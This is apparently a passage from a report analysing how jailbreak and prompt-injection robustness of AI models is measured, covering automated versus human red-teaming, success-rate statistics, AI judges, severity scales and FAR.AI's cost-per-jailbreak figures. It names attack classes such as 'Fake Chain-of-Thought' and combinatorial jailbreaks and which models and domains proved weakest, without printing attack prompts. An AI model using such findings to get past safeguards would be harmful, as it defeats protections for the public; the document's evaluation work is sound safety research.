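GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, in which the user is the attacker. OpenAI says the trend in GPT-Red's success rates comes from environments it had held back from training, but GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. The result shows that the training worked against GPT-Red, but it may overstate how well Sol would resist an attacker that uses different methods. In the system card's GPT-Red tests, the attacker also controlled only one message, so the tests don't cover attacks that build up over a conversation.

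The rate is also an average over attempts, so it can hide a class of attack that succeeds much more often. An early version of GPT-Red found a class called "Fake Chain-of-Thought", after the term for a model's written reasoning, that succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. OpenAI gives this class's success rate on Sol only as "below 10%", so it could still be far above the average.

### Machines against people

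OpenAI also compared GPT-Red with human testers. Both attacked GPT-5.1 in a copy of the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, in scenarios that OpenAI had not used to train GPT-Red. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, and the human testers found one in 13%.

This evidence concerns prompt injection, which is a different problem from misuse. A program can often verify whether an injection succeeded, for example by checking whether the agent sent the email or deleted the file. A jailbreak in biology produces text, and only someone who knows the subject can judge whether it would help anybody. Reinforcement learning depends on a reliable reward, so GPT-Red's advantage could well be smaller where success is harder to recognise. The target was also several releases old, and OpenAI is reporting on its own system.

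The original contest gives further reasons for caution about the 13%. In its main waves, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models for a share of $40,000 in prizes. They had to make an agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final answer. GPT-5.1 was only in the second wave and received fewer attempts than any other model. Across the contest, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so a model that people attacked less would look harder to break.

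The 13% is also difficult to reconcile with the published results. Dziemian and colleagues report that people broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 35.1% of scenarios, the lowest share for any model. GPT-5.1 was in the same contest, so its share should have been at least as high. OpenAI may have used a different selection of scenarios, different settings or a stricter rule for success in its copy of the contest, but it doesn't explain the gap. It also doesn't report how many attempts either side made, or how much time or money they spent. Gray Swan, which ran the contest, gave developers the attacks on their own models, and OpenAI doesn't say whether GPT-Red learned from any of them.

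Even so, the set-up is unlikely to explain the entire 71-point difference. If the true human figure were 35%, GPT-Red would still have broken more than twice as many scenarios. Software can apply the same effort to every scenario, while contestants choose which ones to work on. Developers need this breadth because a person can't produce as many attacks as training a model requires. The comparison doesn't show whether GPT-Red's best attack is better than the best one a skilled person would write.

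### What people add

The case for using people rests mainly on their ability to come up with new ideas, and the contest provides some evidence for it. Dziemian and colleagues looked for groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in several scenarios. One person wrote all 63 attacks in the largest group, which together succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Three more people supplied all the attacks in the next three groups, so a few skilled contestants accounted for most of the attacks that carried over widely. But people can also get stuck on one trick, and a contestant who submits the same template dozens of times is behaving much like an automated attacker trained with a poor reward.

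Older comparisons mostly favoured people. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) reported that experts got past defences over several messages, at a time when few automated attacks worked that way. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reported a contest with more than 500 participants, in which people succeeded in every scenario and a fixed set of known attacks succeeded in none. However, a fixed set is a weak baseline, and neither result involved anything like GPT-Red.

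OpenAI describes "Fake Chain-of-Thought" as a novel class of attack that its software found, which would suggest that software can invent attacks too. But Dziemian and colleagues use the same name for the strategy with the highest success rate among their human contestants. The attacks themselves may differ, since the contest involved instructions hidden by third parties and OpenAI's claim is about direct attacks. OpenAI also doesn't say when its software made the discovery. The safest reading is that people and software arrived at similar ideas, which fits OpenAI's remark that GPT-Red is especially good at attacks that use "human-like strategies."

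A bigger difference is that someone has to define success for the software. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) reports that human testers found GPT-4o's voice mode sometimes unintentionally answered in an imitation of the user's own voice. An automated search for forbidden requests would not have counted this as a success, because nobody had asked for the imitation, but a tester could recognise the problem just by hearing it.

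Knowledge of the subject helps in a similar way. A biologist can tell that an alarming answer would fail in the laboratory, or that a dull one would solve a real problem. An automated judge can apply some of this knowledge if it has a good marking guide, but experts have to write the guide, and it covers only what they thought to include.

OpenAI's one-message tests don't show how well GPT-Red would do over a long conversation, which matters for misuse because a harmful project usually takes many turns. After OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, testers at the UK's AI Security Institute still found universal jailbreaks in every round.

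Developers still pay for both human and automated red-teaming. OpenAI has long said that it uses manual, automated and mixed methods, as did the four firms it hired for GPT-5.6. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November by the developer Reflection, the contest that began in late 2025 had run six times by August 2026. Reflection and other developers were also paying for a three-week public bounty on injections against agents in real products. Apart from publicity, these companies would have little reason to keep paying human attackers if automated ones already found everything that people find.

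### What a fair comparison would need

A better test would set human and automated attackers against the same frozen version of a current model, with the same safeguards switched on. Both would get the same information. Dziemian and colleagues' contestants could read the conversation before the attack, knew the exact action they had to cause and could watch how the agent replied. Most criminals would not have all this information, but the comparison would still be fair if the software had it too. The same judge would have to score both by the same rule.

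Time and cost are harder to make equal. In two weeks, a person can try a few hundred ideas and software can try millions. If both sides get the same amount of money instead, whoever runs the comparison has to decide whether to count the cost of training the attacker. A developer that already owns GPT-Red can ignore that cost when planning next month's tests, but a smaller company deciding whether to build such a system or hire ten experts has to include it. Reporting results at several budgets would help both, and would show whether people lead at small budgets and fall behind at larger ones.

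The test would also have to report which weaknesses each side found, because totals can't show whether the software found what the people found. If the software succeeded in 84 of 100 scenarios and people succeeded in 13, the software may have broken all 13 that the people broke, or none of them, since 84 and 13 add up to only 97. A developer who dropped the human testers would lose nothing that the test measures in the first case, but in the second would ship a product with 13 weaknesses that the automated campaign missed.

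## What counts as a successful attack

GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, but only 0.05% of its direct injections worked on GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol is the stronger model and had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, but OpenAI also counted successes differently. A scenario counted toward the 84% if at least one attack in it worked, while the 0.05% is the share of all attempts that worked. These two measures can give very different figures for the same campaign.

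### Attempts and tasks

Suppose an attacker wants ten prohibited answers from a model and makes 100 attempts at each. Ten of the 1,000 attempts work, so the success rate per attempt is 1%. If each success produced a different answer, the attacker now has all ten, and the success rate per task within 100 attempts is 100%. If all ten successes produced the same answer, the rate per task is 10%.

The rate per attempt is useful for comparing two versions of a model under the same attack. An attacker cares more about the rate per task, because one success is enough and failures cost little unless they lead to a ban. When attempts are independent and each has the same chance p of working, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

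1 − (1 − p)^k.

For p = 1% and k = 100, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

For its tests with attackers that adapt over a conversation, OpenAI reports the same thing from the defender's side, as a worst-case defender success rate. With a budget of n attempts, the model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in all n. A model that fails 1% of attempts would score about 90% on a budget of ten and 37% on a budget of 100, so the score means little without the budget. "Worst case" also covers only the attacks that somebody tried. Rando and colleagues say nobody can compute the best attack anyone could devise.

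Real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose every attempt succeeds on the same 1% of tasks and fails on the rest. The success rate per attempt is 1%, but 100 attempts break no more tasks than one does. Now suppose the attacker has 100 different tricks, and each task is vulnerable to exactly one of them. The rate per attempt is again 1%, but an attacker who tries all 100 tricks succeeds on every task. With a 1% rate per attempt, 100 attempts could therefore break anywhere from 1% to 100% of tasks, and the only way to find the actual share is to run all 100.

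The formula does help in reading scores close to 100%. In OpenAI's tests of instructions hidden in outside material, the share of queries in which the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. That looks like a gain of less than four points. If attempts were independent, though, the chance that at least one of 100 would work fell from about 98% to 19%. (These were prompt-injection tests, but the arithmetic is the same for jailbreaks.)

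Testers also choose what the denominator of a success rate counts. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Nicola Franco ran four families of automated attack on Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, using 7,826 harmful requests. Franco heads the AI security lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence and has no tie to Anthropic. The strongest family broke Opus 4.8 on 901 requests, or 11.51%, in the results he published in June. This family searches through many versions of a prompt and develops the promising ones, so each attempt is a whole search, and the figure is closer to a success rate per task than per prompt.

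An evaluator could lower the overall success rate by adding more attacks that fail. On Opus 4.8, the weakest family of attacks, which puts each request through six fixed disguises, accounted for 46,956 of the 66,954 attempts but only 85 of the 1,620 successes. The overall success rate was 2.4%, about a fifth of the rate for the strongest family. Franco avoids this problem by reporting the families separately.

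### Who decides that an answer is harmful

Measuring any of these rates requires a way to tell successful attacks from failed ones. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a range of possible rules. Under the loosest, an attack succeeds if the model doesn't refuse, even if its answer is wrong. Under the strictest, the answer must be relevant to the harmful request, factually correct, and complete enough to use, with any steps in an order that works.

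The strict rule is better for estimating how much an attacker gains, but it can hide a weakness. A model that gives a wrong answer has still failed to refuse, and a more knowledgeable successor may give the right one. The paper proposes using the rule alongside tests of refusal, which seems sensible.

The looser kind of figure doesn't measure how often a model gives dangerous help. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra with its safeguards on and found that it refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did not necessarily give dangerous help in the remaining 17.1% of cases. In its earlier assessment of Sol, SecureBio noted that the answers a model gives when it doesn't refuse can differ substantially in risk.

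People can check a model that acts as judge by rating the same replies themselves. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) did this with replies to 17 jailbreak methods. Few of the methods worked on the three models the researchers first considered, so they used Dolphin, which often gives high-quality harmful answers. Testing a judge only on refusals and nonsense doesn't show whether it can recognise a reply that gives real help.

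Even a good judge can distort a low attack success rate. Suppose 100 of 10,000 replies are harmful. The judge catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless replies, which adds 99 false successes. The tester reports 1.89%, nearly twice the true rate of 1%. If the developer then cuts the true rate tenfold, to 0.1%, the rate measured with the same judge falls only to 1.09%, a drop of less than half.

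Repeated attempts make this worse. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of replies and its mistakes were independent, it would declare about 63% of tasks broken after 100 attempts each, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. OpenAI acknowledged in its July card that the grader has to be as robust as the model at a high attacker budget, and it expected scores at that budget to vary more for that reason.

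To address judge error, Franco had a panel of three models recheck each apparent success that a fast scorer had flagged during the attack. In June, an attack counted as successful if two of the three models judged the reply harmful. But one of them confirmed 99–100% of the replies it reviewed, so in practice a single vote from either of the others was enough. The panel was also not fully independent of the first scorer, because Qwen3.7 Max was both on the panel and the scorer for the strongest attack.

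In a later revision, Franco replaced the panel with five models from five companies and required four votes. The strongest attack's success rate fell from 11.51% to 8.52% on Opus 4.8 and from 6.10% to 5.02% on Fable 5. Under that attack, confirmed successes on child-safety requests to Opus 4.8 fell from 206 to 139, but under a different attack, successes on cybersecurity requests rose from 120 to 134. A developer might therefore have chosen to repair different weaknesses first depending on which panel it used.

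Franco also added a newer model, Fable 5.1, and kept every judge's vote, so it is possible to see what each voting rule would have produced. These rates cover the two attack families that he ran in full on all three models:

| Harmful votes needed | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4.45% | 9.91% | 10.39% |
| Two | 4.13% | 9.75% | 9.91% |
| Three | 3.53% | 9.35% | 8.68% |
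| Four | 2.72% | 8.19% | 5.76% |
| All five | 0.82% | 4.11% | 1.37% |

The same attempts on Opus 4.8 give a success rate of 10.39% or 1.37%, depending on the rule for counting a success. Opus 4.8 is the easiest of the three models to break under the two loosest rules but not under the others. Franco argues that a shared panel preserves comparisons between models because it shifts all their rates in the same direction. This holds for Fable 5, which does best under every rule, but not for the other two models, whose order changes with the rule. He advises stating the rule whenever those two are compared.

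Most of the drop in the last row comes from Gemini 3.8 Flash, which classified 20.0% of the flagged replies as harmful, while the other four judges each classified between 58.3% and 66.5% as harmful. When all five must agree, the result therefore depends mostly on Gemini. Determining whether Gemini's rate is too low or the other four rates are too high would require people to rate many of the replies.

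Blank replies also affect the comparison. Fable 5 returned text in 56.1% of attempts, against 91.0% for Opus 4.8. Among attempts that got a reply, the strongest attack succeeded 9.74% of the time on Fable 5 and 10.13% on Opus 4.8, so Franco attributes most of Fable 5's advantage under that attack to the model declining more often. The overall success rate is the better guide for someone choosing the safer product, since a blank reply gives an attacker nothing. The rate among attempts that got a reply becomes important if the developer later makes the model more willing to answer.

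The panel reviewed only the replies that the first scorer had flagged, so it could remove false successes but could not recover harmful replies that the scorer had missed. The share of flagged replies it confirmed ranged from 15.5% to 93.8% across campaigns, which suggests that the scorers were flagging very different things. Franco attacked Fable 5.1 with a newer attacker model than the one he used on the other two, so some of Fable 5.1's apparent weakness may come from the attacker. None of his tests reproduced the filters and monitoring that surround a deployed product.

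Nobody has checked a large sample of the panel's decisions by hand, but Franco read some of the replies to Fable 5.1 that all five judges had called harmful. About a fifth opened with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing, and most of these then supplied what the attacker had asked for. A judge that read only the opening lines would have scored them as successful defences.

The choice of requests may matter more than the choice of judges. Franco's list ranges from insults and copyright infringement to ransomware, and each request counts equally. On cybersecurity requests alone, under the same two attack families and the four-vote rule, the attack success rates were 9.24% for Opus 4.8, 0.28% for Fable 5 and 1.17% for Fable 5.1. The model with the worst overall score did fairly well on cybersecurity, one of the areas where developers most fear catastrophe.

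In computer security, a program can often check whether an attack worked, but some judgement is still needed. SEC-bench Pro tests whether a model can find flaws in the engines that run code inside web browsers. OpenAI found that the test's public grader couldn't reliably determine whether the model had triggered the intended flaw or a different one, and had a second AI agent audit each solution.

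### How many requests make a jailbreak universal

A jailbreak that works on one request may have succeeded by chance or because of that request's wording, so testers want to see it work on others. FAR.AI sets the threshold at three quarters of the requests in a domain, while OpenAI asked for "multiple examples" with GPT-5.6 but didn't specify how many.

The choice of threshold can determine whether a technique counts as universal. Suppose a technique works on half of all requests, and a tester tries it on ten chosen at random. It would count as universal about 95% of the time if the rule required at least three successes, but about 5% of the time if the rule required more than three quarters, meaning at least eight.

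These rules serve different purposes. FAR.AI ranks developers against each other, so it needs a fixed threshold that it can apply to all of them, and a high one leaves less room for dispute. OpenAI was looking for weaknesses to fix before launch. A low threshold made sense for that purpose because letting a weak technique through to the next stage only meant some extra testing, while screening out a strong one might have meant shipping a model with an unfixed vulnerability. But a count of "universal jailbreaks" from OpenAI's screening would therefore make the same model look worse than FAR.AI's count would.

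Anthropic's draft severity scale grades the breadth of a technique instead of setting a single threshold. A technique that works on only one software flaw gets zero for breadth, and the score rises with the number of distinct targets, tasks and types of attack the technique covers.

### Whether the model still works

A jailbreak can get past every safeguard and still be of little use to the attacker. It may distract the model so much that the model answers badly, or the model may lose track of a long task halfway through. Testers therefore also measure capability retention, which is how much of its normal ability the model keeps under the jailbreak.

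With blocking turned off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.6% of CyberGym tasks without a jailbreak and 83.0% with the best universal jailbreak from OpenAI's automated campaign. An attacker who could get that jailbreak past the blocking would therefore have had nearly all of the model's capability.

With blocking on, the attacker at first solved 10.0% of the tasks, so blocking stopped about seven in eight of those the jailbroken model could otherwise have solved. A 10.0% rate is still more worrying here than on single questions, because the attacker had to get past the safeguards throughout a whole job. After OpenAI's repairs, the rate for this attack was 0%.

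That 0% is not direct evidence about other attacks, including modified versions of the same one. The UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, some of which kept working throughout long tasks that involved finding and exploiting flaws. Those jailbreaks did not appear to reduce the model's performance on public tests.

A measured success rate of zero also has a margin of error. If an attack fails on all 300 tasks in a test, for example, its true success rate on tasks of that kind could still be about 1%. An attacker who can try thousands of tasks, or retry the same ones, would eventually succeed even at that rate.

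Retention is hard to measure when the test is too easy. For Astra, OpenAI used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser engine into working attacks. Astra scored 100% without any jailbreak, even at the lowest level of reasoning effort that OpenAI tried. Under the scoring that OpenAI describes for its capability tests, a flaw earns full credit if any one of five attempts achieves complete control over what code runs. If a jailbreak cut Astra's success rate from 100% to 60% per attempt, its score would fall only to about 99%, and the jailbreak would seem to have barely reduced the model's abilities.

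OpenAI suspects that past exposure to the flaws inflated Astra's score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. Such recall could survive a jailbreak that badly damaged the model's ability to work out something new.

Results also depend on whether a test gives credit for partial progress. ExploitBench gives credit for each of 16 steps towards control of a system, so a model that completes 12 scores 75% for that flaw. ExploitGym, another test that OpenAI ran on Astra, gives no credit unless the model runs its own code on the target and a judge confirms that it used the intended flaw. The same 12 steps would score nothing there. Both rules are reasonable, because partial progress is useful to an expert who can finish the job but much less useful to a novice.

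### Rating how bad a jailbreak is

Developers need to rank jailbreaks to decide which to fix first and which to report to a government. For Astra, OpenAI first assessed coverage gain, which is roughly how much help the jailbreak unlocked that OpenAI's policies prohibit. If there was a gain, it then assessed how much the jailbreak reduced the model's ability. In cybersecurity, it screened jailbreaks on a small part of ExploitBench and used the full test to help set their severity.

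The four private firms that attacked Astra found no jailbreak that met these criteria. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got help with writing exploits, and OpenAI then worked to block them. The firms' result is better than the one for GPT-5.6, where their findings led to repairs before launch. But in July a jailbreak counted if it produced prohibited output on multiple examples, and by September the criteria included a demanding test of real exploit work. Astra's safeguards are probably stronger, given its other scores, though the change in criteria may explain some of the difference.

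Anthropic has published a draft scale for computer-security jailbreaks that runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers rate a jailbreak CJS-0 if its capability gain is zero. Otherwise, they add up its scores for capability gain, breadth, ease of use and discoverability, and the total sets a minimum level. They may raise that level, for example if no repair is likely soon, but they may not lower it.

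To rate "capability gain" on this scale, Anthropic compares what the attacker can do with the jailbreak to what the attacker could already do with other tools. Retention, which OpenAI's CyberGym test measured, instead compares the jailbroken model with the same model before the jailbreak. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell at that time, when nothing else could, would have rated highly, but one that does so today rates CJS-0 because every scanner already detects the flaw. The model might perform perfectly in both cases, so a test of retention alone would give them the same score.

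A rating on Anthropic's scale can also change while the model stays the same. A technique scores zero for discoverability while a trusted researcher keeps it confidential, and gets the full score once it is public. This helps developers decide what to repair now, but it makes the scale less suitable for comparing two developers' safeguards, since one developer's ratings may be worse only because somebody posted a jailbreak online.

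On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it was working with unnamed industry partners to define a common rating system for jailbreaks. The Frontier Model Forum's draft scheme would fit that description, as OpenAI co-founded the Forum. Anthropic also developed its own scale with industry partners, and in late November it still described the scale on its page as an early draft. OpenAI has not publicly tied its announcement to either scheme. The designers of any common system will have to decide whether to compare a jailbroken model with the same model before the jailbreak or with the attacker's other tools, because a jailbreak that preserves all of a model's ability can still give an attacker nothing new.

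## What a compute budget shows

OpenAI used 700,000 A100e GPU-hours to attack GPT-5.6, enough to run 80 A100s continuously for a year, or nearly 1,000 for a month. If renting an A100 costs $1.50 an hour (an assumed price, not OpenAI's), that would cost just over $1 million. An intelligence agency could easily afford this, but it would be a serious expense for a criminal gang.

OpenAI published an estimate of only 200,000 GPU-hours for GPT-6 Astra, a model it rated as more dangerous. The estimate includes only the computing Astra did to answer attacks in one measured portion of the campaign. It leaves out the attacker models that wrote the attacks and the helper models that assisted them. Because it covers much less than the earlier figure, the drop of more than two thirds does not show that OpenAI cut its computing by that much. If Astra's answers took up two sevenths of the computing in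 the measured portion, that portion alone would have used 700,000 GPU-hours.

OpenAI hasn't published the actual share. It also doesn't say which models' computing the GPT-5.6 total includes, so outsiders can't tell whether its effort rose or fell between July and September. Others measure their campaigns in different units. Franco counted attempts, for example, while FAR.AI reported several hundred thousand prompts in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

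### What an hour buys

The number of attempts that fit in a GPU-hour depends mainly on how long each attempt takes. If a single question and answer use ten seconds of an A100's time, 700,000 GPU-hours allow about 250 million attempts. If each attempt is a two-hour computer-security task, the same budget allows 350,000. The campaign with fewer attempts may well be the better test, because serious misuse usually takes many steps, but a reader who sees only the total hours can't tell which campaign took place.

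OpenAI says that more efficient attackers such as GPT-Red let it test Astra more effectively for a given amount of computing. Its internal team also used the model's private reasoning and the exact safeguard policies in much of its work on Astra. With that access, an hour of OpenAI's testing probably finds more than an hour of an outsider's, even with identical software.

Repetition lowers the yield, because rewording one idea a million times uses as much computing as trying a million ideas.

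What a compute budget shows also depends on the type of attack and the type of harm. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) proposes measuring robustness by how many arithmetic operations an attacker's computers must perform, instead of by success rate over a fixed number of queries. By that measure, making a model larger protected it well against gradient-based attacks, which need a lot of computing, but hardly at all against ready-made templates, which need little. Within a single model, the computing needed to get a harmful answer varied by up to about five times between categories of harm. A developer could therefore use most of a large budget on compute-heavy attacks in a well-defended category and miss an attack elsewhere that needs little computing.

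Some attacks need little compute and depend more on imagination. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI said in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that as a machine-learning researcher he was surprised that many of the most effective techniques "aren't technical at all".

### The statistics of finding nothing

Suppose testers make 3,000 attempts and all fail. If the attempts were independent and each had a 0.1% chance of success, this would happen about 5% of the time (0.999^3,000). A higher success rate would make it even less likely, so statisticians call 0.1% the 95% upper bound on the success rate. In general, when every attempt fails, the bound is about 3 divided by the number of attempts, a shortcut known as the rule of three.

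Even if the success rate is bounded at 0.1% per attempt, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts could have up to a 63% chance of success. To be 95% confident that this chance is below 5%, testers would need about 58,000 failures in a row, or about 58 for every attempt the attacker will make. That ratio stays the same at any scale. This is one good argument for very large budgets, since the attackers of a popular model may together make many attempts.

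Those 58,000 attempts also have to be independent. If the 3,000 attempts in the example were 30 ideas with 100 rewordings each, and the rewording made no difference, the testers effectively ran only 30 trials. That raises the upper bound a hundredfold, to about 10%.

More seriously, the bound applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as the tested ones. A lock with eight ten-digit dials, for example, has 100 million combinations. A tester who tries 3,000 of them at random will almost certainly fail to open it, and will correctly conclude that a random combination works less than 0.1% of the time. That bound doesn't cover a burglar who can feel each dial click into place and so needs at most 80 tries.

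An adaptive attacker's attempts differ from the tested attacks because each reply may show the attacker which part to change. An attacker with a new idea departs even further from those tests. Running more of the same tests tightens the bound on the success rate of the tested attacks, but doesn't show how often either attacker would succeed.

When OpenAI tested Astra by replaying known computer-security jailbreaks and systematically varying established attacks, it got no successful exploits on its benchmark. When it searched for new techniques, it did get help with developing exploits. The tests differed slightly, since help with an exploit is a lower bar than a working one. Still, someone who saw only the results from the replays and variations would have overestimated the safeguards.

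A compute budget would be more informative if developers also published what the search found and when. If the last third of the hours turned up only techniques that testers already knew, that attacker was probably running out of new ones. The Good–Turing estimate puts the chance that the next success will use a new technique at roughly the number of techniques seen exactly once, divided by the total number of successes. If ten techniques appeared only once among 200 successes, about one success in 20 should still use a new technique. This estimate, too, holds only while the attacker keeps searching in the same way.

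### FAR.AI's price for a jailbreak

FAR.AI measures how many dollars a search costs the attacker. Its technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), describes 67 building blocks for attacks, taken mostly from public papers, code repositories and online communities. Some carry the harmful request, while others add to it, disguise it or follow it up. Software combines them in more than 100 million valid ways.

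Timm and colleagues drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer picked another 500 by judgement. They ran all 1,500 in June and July on the hosted versions of four leading models, using 360 harmful requests split evenly across five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and computer security. Half of the requests ask for technical details with little legitimate use, and experts reviewed these. The other half state their harmful purpose more openly.

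Running every combination on every request would have taken too much compute, so the testers screened them in three stages. They first tried each combination on eight requests in a domain and kept those that succeeded on at least four. They then tried these on 24 new requests and kept those that succeeded on at least half. Finally, they ran the remaining combinations on all 72 requests in the domain and counted those that succeeded on at least three quarters as universal jailbreaks. The first stage should discard few universal jailbreaks, since a combination that works exactly three quarters of the time would pass it about 97% of the time.

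| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average spend per jailbreak found at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | none found; estimated above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | none found; estimated above $14,000 |

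The difference between the top and bottom halves of the table is too large to be due to chance. More than three quarters of the expert's combinations worked on Grok 4.5 in at least one domain, and none worked on Fable 5 or Sol. When the testers made each of the 180 technical requests up to ten times without a jailbreak, Grok 4.5 gave prohibited help on 15, Gemini and Sol on one each, and Fable 5 on none.

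The expert did best where random search did best. Across the ten combinations of the two weaker models and the five domains, the two methods' success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93. Low-effort random testing can therefore show a developer where its model is weak, but it badly understates how weak.

### How the dollar figures work

The $58 is simple division: everything Timm and colleagues spent on random search against Grok 4.5, divided by the 63 jailbreaks it found. A real attacker may need only one jailbreak, and the 63 may include many versions of the same idea. So the technical report also models an attacker who works through the combinations in random order and stops at the first reliable one. With the standard settings, the expected cost is

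c × (8 + 95s) × (V / W) × R.

Here c is the average price of one attempt, and the bracket is the average number of attempts per combination. The attacker always makes eight attempts and continues to 103 with probability s, the chance that a combination passes the opening stage. A standard sample-size calculation gives 103 as the number of attempts needed to tell a technique that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time. V is the number of combinations in the pool and W is the number expected to pass both tests, so V / W is roughly how many the attacker must try to find one that passes both.

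R corrects for repetition. The researchers measure the similarity of each pair of successful combinations by dividing the number of building blocks the two share by the number found in either, ignoring blocks common to the whole pool. For ten equally good jailbreaks, R would be 1 if they were all entirely different and 5.5 if every pair had a similarity of one half. R is higher in the second case because the ten would amount to fewer than two separate weaknesses, and an attacker would have to search much longer to find one of them.

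Under this cost model, the first universal jailbreak costs between $102 and $206 for Grok 4.5 in the four domains where testers found any, and between $307 and $581 for Gemini. Within a single domain, the figure depends heavily on the measure used. For Grok 4.5 in computer security, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports an average spend of $24 per jailbreak, while the modelled cost of the first one is $206.

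The technical report doesn't support the same announcement's claim that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that drew out harmful information "across every domain we tested". In the report, $58 is the cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and no combination was universal for Grok 4.5 in biology.

The $14,000 was calculated differently, because a cost per jailbreak can't be computed when no jailbreaks were found. Timm and colleagues use the rule of three instead. After no successes in 1,000 random combinations, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of combinations work, so an attacker would have to try at least 333 on average. An attacker could still succeed sooner, with about a one-in-four chance of success within the first 100 tries if the rate were exactly 0.3%. At that rate, 300,000 out of 100 million combinations would work.

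This figure mostly reflects how long the testers searched. The technical report gives the same floor, $14,200, for all twelve pairings of model and domain in which the testers found nothing, including biology for Grok and Gemini. If they had tried 10,000 combinations and again found nothing, the floor would have been about ten times as high, even with the same models and safeguards.

There is also reason to think the $14,200 floor is too high, because it stays the same whether the modelled attacker screens each combination with eight attempts or tests every one with the full 103. By the published formula, screening should save most of the money when nearly every combination fails, since eight attempts cost about a thirteenth as much as 103. If $14,200 is the right floor for an attacker who tests everything in full, the floor for one who screens would be nearer $1,100. That would still put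 Fable 5 and Sol well above the other two models, but FAR.AI's claim that costs vary more than a hundredfold would then depend on how far the true costs for Fable 5 and Sol exceed the floor.

### What the judge missed

A judge based on GPT-5.4-mini counted an answer as a jailbreak if it complied, addressed the actual request and contained enough of the harmful details that the researchers had listed in advance. When they compared its decisions with people's labels on 600 answers, it had wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the harmless ones but missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks.

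That miss rate has a large effect because the pass mark is 75%. A technique that truly worked on every request would score about 76% on average, while one that worked on 90% of them would score about 69% and fail. The counts for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably too low, as Timm and colleagues acknowledge.

In biology, the judge missed a third of the real jailbreaks, so even a perfect technique would score only about 67%. This may partly explain why no current model had a universal jailbreak there, but it can't be the whole reason, because the expert's combinations reached the required score in biology ten times on the older Grok 4.3. The defences in biology are probably stronger too, since filters in front of Gemini and Grok 4.5 blocked at least 80% of plain biology requests before the model answered.

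Jailbreaks missed by the judge are unlikely to explain the zeros for Fable 5 and Sol. People read 200 randomly chosen answers from two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no jailbreaks.

### What the Minimal Standard asks

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard requires that no known or readily discoverable attack built from the same 67 blocks reliably get a model to give usable help with computer attacks or weapons capable of mass casualties. "Readily" is open to interpretation, but it would be hard to argue that attacks are not readily discoverable when 63 of 1,000 random tries succeed.

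To meet the standard, Timm and colleagues recommend monitoring the model's reasoning and internal activations and filtering both requests and answers. They also want developers to test combinations of attacks, since a model may resist each technique alone but fail when two are combined. Comparing a model with the developer's previous one can mislead. For example, Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreaks in biology, an improvement on Grok 4.3, but it had about as many or more in the other four domains.

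Version 1.0 excludes attacks that adjust to the target's replies, because running such searches across thousands of combinations would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues say these searches work particularly well against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The leaderboard therefore estimates costs only for an attacker who doesn't learn from the replies. Those costs depend heavily on who is searching. With grey-box access, the UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, often within hours, though OpenAI had worked to block them before FAR.AI began testing Sol.

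FAR.AI's testers also used ordinary conversations without tools, and did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate. They argue that accounting for accuracy would not change the ranking, which seems right given the gap in the counts, but inaccuracies could reduce the useful help an attacker gets for $58.

### Whose cost each number measures

GPU-hours measure the defender's effort, while FAR.AI's dollar figures and a testing team's working hours estimate the money or time an attacker would need. A developer can use a lot of compute on testing and still sell a model that is easy to break. Suppose one company uses 700,000 GPU-hours, finds 1,000 jailbreaks and blocks half of them. Another uses 10,000 GPU-hours on a model with better safeguards and finds almost nothing. The first company's model is less secure, even though the company used 70 times as much compute to test it.

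Converting the compute budget into dollars doesn't show how hard GPT-5.6 is to break. At $1.50 an hour, OpenAI's budget would cover about 18,000 Grok jailbreaks at $58 each, but OpenAI spent it on finding as many weaknesses as possible, while an attacker can stop after finding one.

Dollars are a better unit than expert hours for comparing models under the same attacks, but they leave out the skilled work of building the attack toolkit. Timm and colleagues say their figures assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, and should serve as a relative measure of difficulty for everyone else. Expert hours count that skill directly, but they depend on which experts took part and how much they could see.

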